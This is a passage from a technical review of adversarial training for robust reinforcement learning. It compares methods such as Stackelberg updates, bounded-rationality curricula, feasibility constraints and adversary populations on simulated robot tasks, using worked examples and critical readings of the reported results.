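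Their method adds random noise to every parameter update, a technique called Langevin dynamics. In theory, the goal is a probability distribution over policies for each player instead of a single policy. In practice, each player takes between 1 and 15 noisy steps per round and then moves its network toward their running average. Two noisy steps from a false solution reduce the expected value of $xy$. For example, at $(1,0.5)$ with a step size of 0.1, it falls from 0.5 to 0.489. The proof shows that the noise pushes the players off the false solution on average, but it doesn't show that they reach the equilibrium. It uses 100 times as much noise as the researchers' own runs on this example.

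Kamalaruban and colleagues then trained DDPG policies on eight MuJoCo tasks with Tessler and colleagues' noisy action model at $\alpha=0.1$, and tested them with altered mass and friction. Averaged over five training runs, the Langevin version performed better than both ordinary gradient updates and an extragradient method. It also did well on the inverted pendulum, where action-robust training had failed before. But the tuning favored the Langevin version, since they chose the best of 24 exploration settings for it on each task and the best of 6 for each baseline.

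Another experiment removed the adversary and kept only the parameter noise, with one noisy step per update. The resulting policies were about as robust as, or more robust than, those the other two methods trained with an adversary. Much of the gain may therefore come from the noise and not from a better solution to the game.

### The protagonist as leader

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, changed the game to match the order of events in deployment. They made it a Stackelberg game, in which the protagonist (the leader) commits first and the adversary (the follower) responds. The protagonist's update accounts for how the adversary will react.

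Suppose the return is $xy+\tfrac12y^2$. The adversary's best response to $x$ is $y=-x$, which leaves the protagonist with $-\tfrac12x^2$. The ordinary gradient for $x$ is $y$, which treats the adversary as fixed. The Stackelberg gradient adds the effect of the adversary's reaction:

$$\underbrace{y}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{(-1)(x+y)}_{\text{effect of the reaction}}=-x.$$

The adversary's current position cancels out, so the protagonist moves directly toward $x=0$. For neural networks, computing the adversary's reaction requires second derivatives. For an adversary with 5,000 parameters, these form a matrix with 25 million entries, which the algorithm must also invert. Convergence is guaranteed only if training starts close enough to a solution.

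Huang and colleagues also gave the adversary a new objective, so that the game is no longer zero-sum:

$$\lambda\,\big[-J(\pi,\nu)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,J^*(\nu).$$

$J^*(\nu)$ is the best return that any protagonist could get against this adversary, and a third policy is trained to estimate it. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the usual adversary, while at $\lambda=0.5$ the adversary maximizes the protagonist's regret. For example, suppose every policy scores 0 under an impossible disturbance, while under a difficult one the protagonist scores 2 and the best policy scores 10. The usual adversary picks the impossible disturbance. At $\lambda=0.5$ the adversary scores 4 for the difficult one and 0 for the impossible one, so it picks the difficult one. As the protagonist learns to handle a disturbance, the adversary has to find another that is hard but still solvable.

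Their first task was a simulated highway merge in which the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. The baseline was a zero-sum game with three adversary updates per protagonist update. After about 20 iterations, the adversary had learned to block the lane, and the protagonist's reward stayed at its minimum for the rest of training. With the new method at $\lambda=0.5$, the protagonist learned to merge and then move straight on to the far lane. It also scored much higher than the baseline across the range of aggressiveness levels tested.

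The second task was a simulated moon lander, with an adversary that could delay each command by up to 10 steps. The new method beat the baselines, most clearly for fixed delays of up to three steps. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 for $\lambda$ worked best, while 0.6 and 1 made the policy too cautious. An automatic rule for adjusting $\lambda$ during training did about as well as the best fixed values. When Huang and colleagues kept $\lambda=0.5$ but replaced the Stackelberg gradient with ordinary alternating updates, the results varied more between runs. This suggests that the gradient helps beyond what the new objective provides, although the evidence comes from five training runs on small tasks.

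*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) similarly reports that adversarial training was quite unstable with teams of agents and that a Stackelberg version was more stable.

### An adversary that becomes rational gradually

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start with a nearly random adversary and make it more precise as the protagonist improves. They add SAC's bonus for random actions, an entropy bonus, to both players' objectives. The adversary's best policy then becomes

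$$\nu(d\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{-Q(s,d)/\tau},$$

where $Q(s,d)$ is the protagonist's expected return after disturbance $d$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the adversary is. In the earlier example of bracing for a push, a robot that braces right gets 4 if the push comes from the left and 8 if it comes from the right. At $\tau=40$, the adversary pushes from the left 52% of the time. This rises to 73% at $\tau=4$ and 98% at $\tau=1$. Players that respond in this smooth way, each allowing for the other's randomness, are at a quantal response equilibrium. It approaches a Nash equilibrium as both temperatures fall to zero.

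Smoothing can also stop the circling. In the $xy$ game, if the protagonist is penalized by $0.05x^2$ and the adversary by $0.05y^2$, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 0.995 instead of increasing it. These penalties leave the equilibrium at zero, but in most games such terms move it, which is a reason to remove them by the end of training.

QARL uses SAC for both players. It draws the adversary's temperature from a distribution and shifts the mean of that distribution from 0.05 toward 0.001. Each shift must keep the protagonist's expected return above a chosen minimum. The protagonist's own temperature follows the usual SAC schedule.

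Reddi and colleagues trained ten policies per method on each of 15 simulated tasks, with strong disturbance forces. They then measured each policy's return against a newly trained adversary, and its return with altered masses and friction but no adversary. The table gives the average change relative to plain SAC. "Gradual force" raises the adversary's maximum force, instead of its rationality, on the same kind of schedule.

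| Method | Against a new adversary | With altered physics |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin sampling | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Gradual force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

QARL leads on both measures, and the weak result for gradual force suggests that making the protagonist's task easier at first isn't enough by itself. However, the 48.7% comes largely from a few tasks with very low scores. On the Hopper standing task, the average return rose from 4 to 12, which counts as a 200% improvement. The median gain over the 15 tasks is about 26% for QARL and 3% for the 2017 method. The data for Hopper standing also look wrong, because plain SAC has a return of 248 against the new adversary and only 8 without one. The Langevin version was at a disadvantage because it trained against altered actions and then faced forces.

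### Convergence results from 2025 and 2026

Recent proofs mostly concern games much simpler than robot control. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general way to turn an algorithm whose average strategy converges into one whose last strategy does. For a two-player zero-sum game with $d$ actions per player, the error after $T$ rounds is of order $\log d/T$, so going from 10 actions to 100 doubles the bound. The result assumes that each player learns how all its actions would have done against the opponent's current strategy, whereas a robot learns only what happened after the action it took. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) addresses games with this limited feedback.

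Two papers study settings closer to adversarial training with neural networks. One of them, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), trains a driving policy against an adversary that generates the paths of other vehicles. It proves that, in an idealized version of the game, alternating soft updates bring the players closer to equilibrium every round when a penalty keeps the adversary close to a reference distribution. Like QARL, it relies on smoothing the players' responses.

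*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a weaker result, that robust policy-gradient training converges to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes that gradients change smoothly and that the adversary's problem has a single well-defined solution nearby. A point with zero gradient may not be an equilibrium, as the example from Kamalaruban and colleagues shows.

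### Stability across random seeds

Pinto and colleagues nevertheless listed better training stability among the benefits of their method, meaning that fewer of their 50 runs per task went badly and the final return depended less on the random seed. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the updates keep the controlled system stable and reach an equilibrium. A method can produce consistently good returns without reaching an equilibrium. If the two players' policies cycle but the walker always walks well, every run ends with a good walker even though none has converged.

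The setup of the 2017 experiments also limited how much damage alternating updates could do. The adversary had a fixed force limit, and TRPO kept each update small. Plain TRPO often failed on tasks like Walker2d, so there were many bad runs that the adversary's disturbances could prevent.

With a stronger adversary or a harder task, the effect can reverse. In one task used by Reddi and colleagues, the protagonist must swing a pole upright and earns reward only when the pole is nearly upright. Tested without disturbances, policies from the 2017 method averaged 49, compared with 186 for plain SAC, probably because the adversary had kept the protagonist from finding the reward during training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) offers a general reason, which is that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning to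 upset it is easier than learning to control it.

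## How strong the adversary should be

A strong adversary can stop the protagonist from learning, as Zhai and colleagues warned. Even when training works perfectly, too strong an adversary makes the policy over-conservative. A max-min policy gives up return to guard against the worst permitted disturbance, which brings no benefit if nothing that bad happens in use.

### What excess strength costs

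Suppose a robot has two gaits. Under a disturbance of strength $F$, the fast gait returns $100-30F$ and the slow gait $60-5F$. The robot can also stand still, for a return of 0. No option's return increases with $F$, so max-min training compares them at the highest strength the adversary may use.

| Strength | Fast gait | Slow gait | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 57.5 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
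| 2 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 12 | −260 | 0 | 0 |

Training selects the fast gait when the disturbance limit is below 1.6 and the slow gait when it is above 1.6. If the limit is 2 but the real disturbance is 0.5, the robot gets a return of 57.5 instead of the 85 it would get with the fast gait. Above 12, even the slow gait has a negative return, so the best policy is not to move.

A limit that is too low can also reduce the return. A policy trained at a limit of 1 uses the fast gait, which returns only 10 if the real strength is 3, while the slow gait would return 45.

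Over-conservatism has three separate causes:

- The adversary's disturbances are larger than any the robot meets in use.
- Each disturbance is realistic by itself, but the adversary combines disturbances that can't occur together.
- The adversary can create conditions in which every policy fails.

Lowering the force limit deals with the first cause but works poorly for the other two, because it also removes large disturbances that are realistic and manageable.

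### Worst cases chosen independently

Rectangular uncertainty sets are the standard example of disturbances that can't occur together. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, distinguish two forms. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary picks the transition probabilities separately for every pair of state and action:

$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{U}_{s,a}.$$

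Because the set is a product, it contains every combination of individual choices. In an $s$-rectangular set, the adversary chooses independently in each state but makes one joint choice for all the actions in that state.

Independence between states can make training over-conservative. Suppose a robot drives along an open road and back. Each leg earns 50 points, minus 10 per unit of headwind or plus 10 per unit of tailwind. A steady wind of up to 2 units takes as many points from one leg as it adds to the other, so the total is always 100. But the robot's velocity is part of its state, so the two legs consist of different states, and a rectangular adversary can apply a headwind of 2 on both, which reduces the total to 60. If a round trip on a sheltered road earns 80 in any weather, max-min training produces a policy that takes the sheltered road and earns 20 points less than it would on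 the open road in every steady wind.

The earlier example of bracing for a push shows the difference between the two forms of rectangularity. An $(s,a)$-rectangular adversary can pick a different push for each way of bracing, so the robot can guarantee only 4. An $s$-rectangular adversary must pick one push for both, so a robot that randomizes can guarantee 6. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that $(s,a)$-rectangular sets may produce more conservative policies. Adversaries that choose a force or an action from the current state alone are $s$-rectangular, since their choice in one state doesn't restrict their choice in the next.

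If the adversary's choices in different states can depend on each other in any way, finding the worst case for even one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that such dependence arises naturally when states share parameters, but that the state-by-state equations behind most algorithms then typically fail. A policy that uses only the current state may also no longer be optimal. In the wind example, the outward leg reveals the wind on the way back, and only a policy with memory can use that information.

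Goyal and Grand-Clement propose a compromise. They build every transition distribution as a fixed mixture of a few shared factors,

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^{i}_{sa}\,w_i,$$

and let the adversary choose each factor $w_i$ from its own set. Changing one factor changes every state that uses it, so the adversary can't tailor its choice to each state. The worst case remains efficient to compute, and there is always an optimal policy that doesn't need to randomize. In their numerical examples, the resulting policy did better under the nominal dynamics than the policy for an $s$-rectangular set.

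Another option is to limit how often the dynamics can depart from nominal. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, covers "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which allow departures in only a limited number of states. The limit on parameter change per step that Zouitine and colleagues use is a similar remedy.

### Conditions that no policy can handle

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, by JB Lanier and colleagues, addresses adversaries that can make the task impossible. In its simplest example, an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and the robot is penalized for a failed search. The adversary always chooses the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to search, even though in actual use the bowl is always in an unlocked cabinet and the robot should always search.

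Their Lava World task shows the same thing in a learned policy. A robot stands on a small platform surrounded by lava in a 5-by-5 grid and searches for a goal it can't see. It loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. An unrestricted adversary puts the goal in the lava. The robot then loses 20 points if it searches the platform but only 15 if it jumps into the lava right away, so it learns to jump. It would do the same if the goal were one step away on the platform.

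The remedy is to call an environment $\xi$ feasible only if some policy can reach a chosen return $\lambda$ there:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,\xi)\ge\lambda.$$

When the adversary picks an infeasible environment, it receives a penalty larger than any return the protagonist could get. Every infeasible environment is then worse for the adversary than every feasible one, so no Nash equilibrium includes an infeasible one. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which environments are infeasible.

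To find an approximate equilibrium, Lanier and colleagues keep growing lists of protagonist policies and environments. In each round they compute the equilibrium mixture over the current lists, train a new protagonist against the adversary's mixture, and add three random environments. They also train a separate policy in each new environment to estimate the best possible return there. This takes a lot of training, at 6 to 7 million steps per policy on the MuJoCo tasks. The estimate can also be too low if the separate policy trains badly, which makes a hard but feasible environment look impossible and the adversary too weak.

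On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary chose the distribution of random horizontal forces on the torso, and the strongest forces made the task virtually impossible. The ordinary max-min adversary always chose such forces, and training failed. With the feasibility penalty, the policies had good worst-case returns over the feasible environments for all three values of $\lambda$ tested on each robot. Domain randomization and a regret objective, which is another way to handle unbeatable environments, did well only for some values. The comparison favors the feasibility penalty because its training used the same $\lambda$ that defined the test set.

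Requiring feasibility doesn't remove the other causes of over-conservatism. In the gait example, setting $\lambda=10$ excludes only strengths above 10, where even the slow gait returns less than 10 points. Training still produces the slow gait, which returns 27.5 points less than the fast gait when the real strength is 0.5. To get the fast gait, the designer must set $\lambda$ above 52, the best return available at a strength of 1.6.

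### Fixed limits and curricula

Most methods limit the adversary's strength. The limit may be a maximum force, as in the 2017 algorithm, or a share of control such as $\alpha$, which Tessler and colleagues tuned on Hopper. Designers can also make the adversary act or update less often.

The best limit on the adversary's force depends on the robot. Zhai and colleagues trained policies with the 2017 method, using force limits from 1.3 to 5.8, and tested them on robots with altered masses. On the inverted pendulum and the inverted double pendulum, which has a second link hinged to the top of the first, robustness collapsed once the limit passed a certain point. On HalfCheetah, which is hard to destabilize, the limit made no significant difference. On Hopper, robustness rose and fell as the limit increased. A forward push is more likely to topple Hopper than a backward one, so a higher force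 limit doesn't always produce a more damaging adversary.

A curriculum starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it during training, which can keep the protagonist from failing before it has learned anything. Reddi and colleagues got poor results from gradually raising the adversary's force, but better ones from raising its rationality through an entropy schedule. The final force limit determines which policy is best, however the adversary reaches it. At $F=2$, the max-min solution is the slow gait, whether training uses that limit throughout or ends there after a curriculum. Other curricula choose tasks of intermediate difficulty for the current policy. According to Lanier and colleagues, these can produce capable policies but don't guarantee their final robustness.

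### Dissipation constraints

Zhai and colleagues brought H-infinity control's limit on amplification into adversarial training, with a condition that must hold at every step. Let $z_t$ be an output that should stay small, and let $W(s)\ge 0$ play the role of energy stored in the system. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[W(s_{t+1})]-W(s_t)\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\eta^2\|d_t\|-\|z_t\|\big).$$

When both sides are added up over an episode, the intermediate values of $W$ cancel. Since the final value can't be negative, on average

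$$\sum_t\|z_t\|\;\le\;\eta^2\sum_t\|d_t\|+2W(s_0).$$

The disturbances can therefore cause only a proportionate amount of output, apart from an allowance for the starting state.

In the algorithm, a third network learns $W$, and both players' updates include a penalty based on how far the left side of the condition exceeds the right. The penalty pushes the protagonist toward damping disturbances and steers the adversary away from disturbances that would destabilize the system.

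The guarantee doesn't apply to the trained policies. The algorithm uses the reward as $z$, although the reward in a task like Hopper is supposed to be large. It also fits $W$ to the advantage, which is negative whenever an action does worse than average.

The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. The table gives the number of mass combinations, out of 100, in which a policy failed in less than 2% of episodes, averaged over seven training runs. All methods used PPO.

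| Task | No adversary | 2017 method | With dissipation constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 59.2 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 36.3 | 40.6 | 44.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

The constraint helped most on Hopper, where it nearly doubled the number of combinations the policy could handle. In the test of different force limits, it let the two pendulum policies train against stronger adversaries without the collapse seen with the 2017 method.

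### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, changed the adversary's objective instead of adding a constraint. Let $J_c$ be the expected discounted cost over an episode and $J_d$ the expected discounted sum of squared disturbances. The protagonist minimizes, and the adversary maximizes, the ratio $J_c/J_d$. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which policies are best, and it gives a simple gradient with respect to the adversary's parameters $\phi$:

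$$\nabla_\phi\ln\frac{J_c}{J_d}=\frac{\nabla_\phi J_c}{J_c}-\frac{\nabla_\phi J_d}{J_d}.$$

Each term is a relative change. A change in the adversary therefore pays only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the squared disturbance. Doubling every push quadruples $J_d$, so it is worthwhile only if the cost more than quadruples. Once the pole has fallen, pushing harder adds little cost, and the ratio drops, as in this invented example:

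| Size of push | Squared disturbance | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 40 | 2.5 |

An ordinary adversary chooses a push of 4, because it causes the highest cost. The ratio adversary chooses 2.

The formula can also make the adversary too weak. If the cost is 1 even without a disturbance, a push of 0.1 that doesn't change the cost has a ratio of $1/0.01=100$, higher than any in the table. Lee and Lee's algorithm adds a constant to the denominators for numerical stability, which keeps the ratio finite but doesn't remove the incentive to make small pushes.

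The ratio resembles the amplification limited by H-infinity control, but Lee and Lee state that their method gives no formal H-infinity guarantee. Such a guarantee would have to hold for every disturbance, and training finds only one adversary. Lee and Lee also used the ratio in addition to a fixed force limit.

The experiments tested the method, which is built on DDPG, on two pendulum tasks with 20 training runs each. On the double pendulum, an episode ended with a penalty when the tip fell too low. The adversary could push with a force of up to 5, and the tests applied a constant sideways force. Each row below shows the baseline with the lowest average cost of six, including the 2017 method, both action-robust variants and training with random forces.

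| Test force | Cost, ratio method | Cost, best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (2017 method) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (2017 method) |

The differences up to a force of 4 are large relative to the variation between runs, but the difference at 6 is marginal. With altered link masses, the ratio method had the lowest average cost in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the probabilistic action-robust variant. The ratio method's average lead over training with random forces across all nine combinations could be due to chance.

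The ratio method's largest relative gain came when no force was applied during testing, where plain DDPG's cost was about 30 times as high. Part of the advantage may therefore be that the policies learned the basic task better. The update schedules also differed. Lee and Lee's version of the 2017 method froze each player in turn for 10 episodes, so its protagonist was frozen for about half of training.

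On the easier single pendulum, where a fall didn't end the episode, the ratio method had no clear advantage. Its cost was 1.91 without a test force, compared with 0.59 for the 2017 method, and 34.1 under the largest force, compared with 28.5. Neither difference is statistically significant. Lee and Lee suggest that regulating the adversary helps most where an unregulated one would do the most damage. That only partly fits the collapse Zhai and colleagues saw on both pendulums, and two tasks are too few to test the explanation conclusively.

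### When the worst case is worth its price

The argument for accepting some over-conservatism is that average return can be the wrong measure. Lanier and colleagues point to applications where safety, the importance of the mission or regulation requires good performance even in conditions that hardly affect the average.

Suppose the robot with two gaits usually meets a disturbance of strength 0.5 but sometimes one of 3. The slow gait scores 27.5 points less than the fast gait in the usual case and 35 more in the severe one, so it has the higher average only if more than 44% of episodes are severe. Suppose a severe disturbance also makes the robot fall and break when it uses the fast gait, which is as bad as losing a further 2,000 points. The slow gait is then better on average if more than one episode in 75 is severe. If the fall could injure someone, a designer may reject the fast gait however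 rare severe disturbances are.

This argument justifies preparing for rare disturbances, but not for impossible ones. Designing a policy for a wind that reverses whenever the robot turns around, or for a goal submerged in lava, doesn't make the robot safer.

The limit on the adversary's strength should rest on evidence about the conditions of use. Force recordings from the robot or a similar machine can show how large the pushes get and how long they last. A maximum payload sets a bound on mass. Lanier and colleagues suggest setting the feasibility threshold at the lowest average return that an ideal policy would get in any of the conditions expected in use. They add that tuning the adversary's limits by hand may be easier if there are only a few parameters and this return is unknown.

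Measurements can also show which parameter values occur together. Zouitine and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, with enough data, the smallest region likely to contain the true dynamics is an ellipsoid around the best estimate. If each parameter gets its own range instead, the region becomes a box whose corners combine several extreme values. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only 0.25% of the smallest cube that contains it, so nearly all of the box would be combinations that the data make unlikely.

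The evidence doesn't always have to be precise. For the robot with two gaits, every limit between 1.6 and 12 leads to the same policy. Training at several strengths would show where the policy changes, and the engineer would then only need to find out whether real disturbances exceed 1.6.

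## Training against several adversaries

A protagonist can overfit to its adversary even when the adversary's strength is limited, because the limit doesn't make the disturbances varied. If the adversary always pushes from one side, the protagonist can learn to resist that push and still fall over when pushed from the other side.

### How a protagonist overfits

Suppose a robot can lean left, lean right or stand upright, and the adversary pushes from one side for a whole episode. The cells give the protagonist's return.

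| | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Lean left** | 10 | 0 |
| **Lean right** | 0 | 10 |
| **Stand upright** | 7 | 7 |

The robot learns to lean left against a push from the left. The adversary then does best to push from the right, so the robot learns to lean right, and the two keep reversing like the circling learners described earlier. Standing upright guarantees 7, but the robot never learns it because leaning into the push earns 10 when all pushes come from one side. If each push comes in half of the episodes, leaning either way averages only 5 and standing upright is best. This holds as long as each push comes in at least 30% of the episodes.

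Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, describe the same problem for a robot walking east in a wind from the north or south. A single adversary with a random policy doesn't solve it, because such a policy usually picks a new random push at every time step. Over 100 steps, pushes of one unit in random directions typically add up to about 10 units, while a steady wind of the same strength adds up to 100. The robot learns that pushes mostly cancel, so a steady wind can still topple it.

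### Adversarial populations

Vinitsky and colleagues propose RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations) as a remedy. It starts several adversary networks with different random parameters and picks one, with equal probability, for each episode. After each batch of episodes, PPO updates the protagonist on the whole batch and each adversary on the episodes in which it took part. The objective doesn't reward the adversaries for being different, so any variety comes from their initial parameters and from noise in the gradient estimates.

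The protagonist's motor commands range from −1 to 1, and an adversary can add at most 0.25 to each. Every training run used 70 million steps regardless of population size, so each of three adversaries got about a third of the data.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues tested protagonists against adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while those trained with three generally did well against all the adversaries. The researchers acknowledge that the three adversaries could have been weaker. Also, none of the adversaries from other runs had trained against the protagonist it attacked.

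Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran that harder test by freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary against it. On the inverted pendulum, the RAP policy balanced the pole against its training adversaries but failed against the new one. However, the policy had trained for only 1,000 episodes, while the original RAP runs lasted at least 70,000.

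### Results with altered physics

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested their policies without an adversary, on robots with altered physics. They chose training settings using validation tests that varied the torso's mass and the overall friction. In eight held-out tests, some body parts, and sometimes the floor, had high friction and the rest had low friction. Each cell gives two average returns over ten training runs, the first for the validation tests and the second for the held-out tests.

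| Task | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1182 / 472 | 1094 / 913 | 2039 / 1598 | 2021 / 1565 | 2662 / 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5659 / 5592 | 5593 / 5664 | 5912 / 6046 | 6323 / 6406 | 3864 / 3656 |
| Ant | 6336 / 2908 | 6349 / 3206 | 6432 / 3272 | 6438 / 3203 | 6743 / 3613 |

The population's advantage over a single adversary is large only on Hopper, where training against three adversaries raised the held-out return by 75%. On HalfCheetah, training against five adversaries beat training against one by 13%, with standard deviations of roughly 800 to 1,250 on the individual tests. On Ant, the number of adversaries hardly mattered.

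Training with a single adversary gave almost no improvement on the validation tests, although Pinto and colleagues had reported gains. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that those gains may have depended on applying forces at carefully chosen points on the body.

Domain randomization had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction as the validation tests. It had the highest average on Hopper and Ant. On Hopper, the policies trained with three adversaries scored about 2,100 to 2,200 in five of the eight held-out tests, well above domain randomization's 1,600. In the other three, they scored about 600, less than a Hopper gets for standing still, while domain randomization scored about 1,700. Domain randomization therefore had a much better worst case.

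On HalfCheetah, domain randomization did worse than training with no variation at all. Its policy ran well only at the lowest friction levels. Changing the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 made domain randomization the most robust method. The five-adversary policies had a much higher average over the same ranges, so the original failure probably came more from the training process than from the objective.

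On Hopper, held-out returns rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then roughly declined up to eleven, the most that fit in the machines' memory. The decline may have occurred because each adversary got too little data to learn from, but Vinitsky and colleagues didn't establish this. The extra networks added no running time because the computer could process them together.

### What a population approximates

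A population of adversaries can represent a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among several fixed policies. If $n$ adversaries are sampled with equal probability, they can represent any mixture whose probabilities are multiples of $1/n$. Two adversaries are enough for the leaning robot, while a mixture of 90% and 10% requires ten.

The training objective doesn't require the adversaries to form such a mixture, however. If every adversary $\nu_i$ is free to minimize the protagonist's return, then

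$$\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi,\nu_i)=\min_{\nu}J(\pi,\nu),$$

because all of them can copy the most damaging one. With perfect optimization, a population would therefore give the protagonist the same objective as a single adversary.

The adversaries may become alike, because when the robot leans left, each of them does best to push from the right. If they all switch to that side, the reversals start again. If the adversaries start on opposite sides, the robot may instead learn to stand upright before they switch. It then scores 7 against either push, so neither adversary gains by changing sides. If each adversary starts on a random side, they all start on the same side a quarter of the time when there are three of them, and one time in 512 when there are ten.

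Vinitsky and colleagues expect the adversaries in a population to become identical when the protagonist has only one weakness, which would do no harm. They say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. One test they leave open is to give a single adversary a random input so that it can choose a side for the whole episode. If that worked as well as a population, the benefit of a population would come from the mixed strategy.

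The other explanation is that a population gets closer to the inner minimum, the lowest return that any permitted adversary can cause. Gradient descent from one starting point may stop at a mediocre adversary, and several starting points give more chances of finding a damaging one. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, analyze this idea for adversaries drawn at random and then kept fixed. If a random adversary is nearly as damaging as the worst with probability $p$, then the chance that at least one of $m$ is nearly as damaging reaches $1-\delta$ when

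$$m\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

A 95% chance requires 29 adversaries at $p=0.1$ and about 3,000 at $p=0.001$. Among randomly initialized networks, $p$ is probably very small, so the adversaries need to learn. Dong and colleagues also claim that the number needed grows only in proportion to the desired precision, but their theorem doesn't support this because it gives a minimum size for a sufficiently varied set of adversaries and no maximum.

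### Adversarial herding

Equal sampling has the same weakness as domain randomization, since a high average can hide complete failure against one adversary. Dong and colleagues therefore train on the worst few. Their method, ROLAH, keeps ten adversaries and repeats four steps:

1. Run episodes against each adversary and rank the adversaries by the protagonist's return.
2. Update the three with the lowest returns and leave the other seven unchanged.
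3. Run new episodes against all ten and rank them again.
4. Update the protagonist on episodes against the new worst three.

The protagonist maximizes its average return over the worst three of ten adversaries, which is CVaR at $\varepsilon=0.3$ with adversaries in place of simulators. Kim and Sreenath's reweighted ensemble is a softer version of the same idea.

The main experiments used TRPO and the same kind of forces as Pinto and colleagues. Dong and colleagues tested the trained policies with no disturbance, with random action noise, and against new adversaries trained to defeat them. They repeated the attack with ten random seeds. The cells list normalized returns in that order of test conditions.

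| Task | No adversary | One adversary | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 / 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.74 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.77 / 0.59 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.76 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.67 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.76 / 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.85 / 0.78 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.68 |

ROLAH's clearest lead was against new adversaries, where its return was about twice that of every other method on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Without a disturbance, it had no advantage on Walker2d. RAP also used ten adversaries in this comparison, although Vinitsky and colleagues had found that performance on Hopper declined with more than three. The reported spreads are hard to interpret. They reach 0.44 on Walker2d, but RAP's spread is zero in two of the Hopper tests, which would be surprising across ten separately trained policies.

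With PPO in place of TRPO, ROLAH no longer outperformed training against a single adversary on Hopper. Agents trained against a single adversary scored 0.97, 0.94 and 0.88 in the three tests, compared with 0.97, 0.88 and 0.87 for ROLAH. ROLAH still had the highest averages against new adversaries on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but with spreads of about 0.4.

In an ablation on Hopper, updating all ten adversaries instead of the worst three lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.86 with no disturbance, from 0.91 to 0.81 with action noise, and from 0.84 to 0.63 against new adversaries. The resulting protagonist did badly even against the worst adversary from its training.

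The example of the leaning robot may show why. When the robot leans slightly left, pushes from the right do the most damage. If all the adversaries update, those that push from the left start switching to the right. If only the worst few update, the others keep pushing from the left, and they become the worst again as soon as the robot leans too far right.

Ranking requires many episodes. Each iteration needs two rounds of episodes with all ten adversaries, not counting any extra episodes for the protagonist's update. If the methods ran for the same number of iterations, ROLAH used far more simulated experience than the method with one adversary.

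### Computing the mixture

Another way to preserve variety is to freeze old adversaries and calculate how often to use each one. Lanier and colleagues did this in their work on feasible environments, and *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does it for disturbances. The paper's method, GRAD, grows its lists of protagonists and adversaries as Lanier and colleagues' method does, except that it trains each new adversary against the current mixture of protagonists instead of adding random environments.

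If the leaning robot starts with only "lean left" and "push from the left", the first round adds a push from the right and the second adds leaning right. At equilibrium, the adversary then uses each push half the time, so the third round adds standing upright. The reversals then stop because the old pushes stay on the list.

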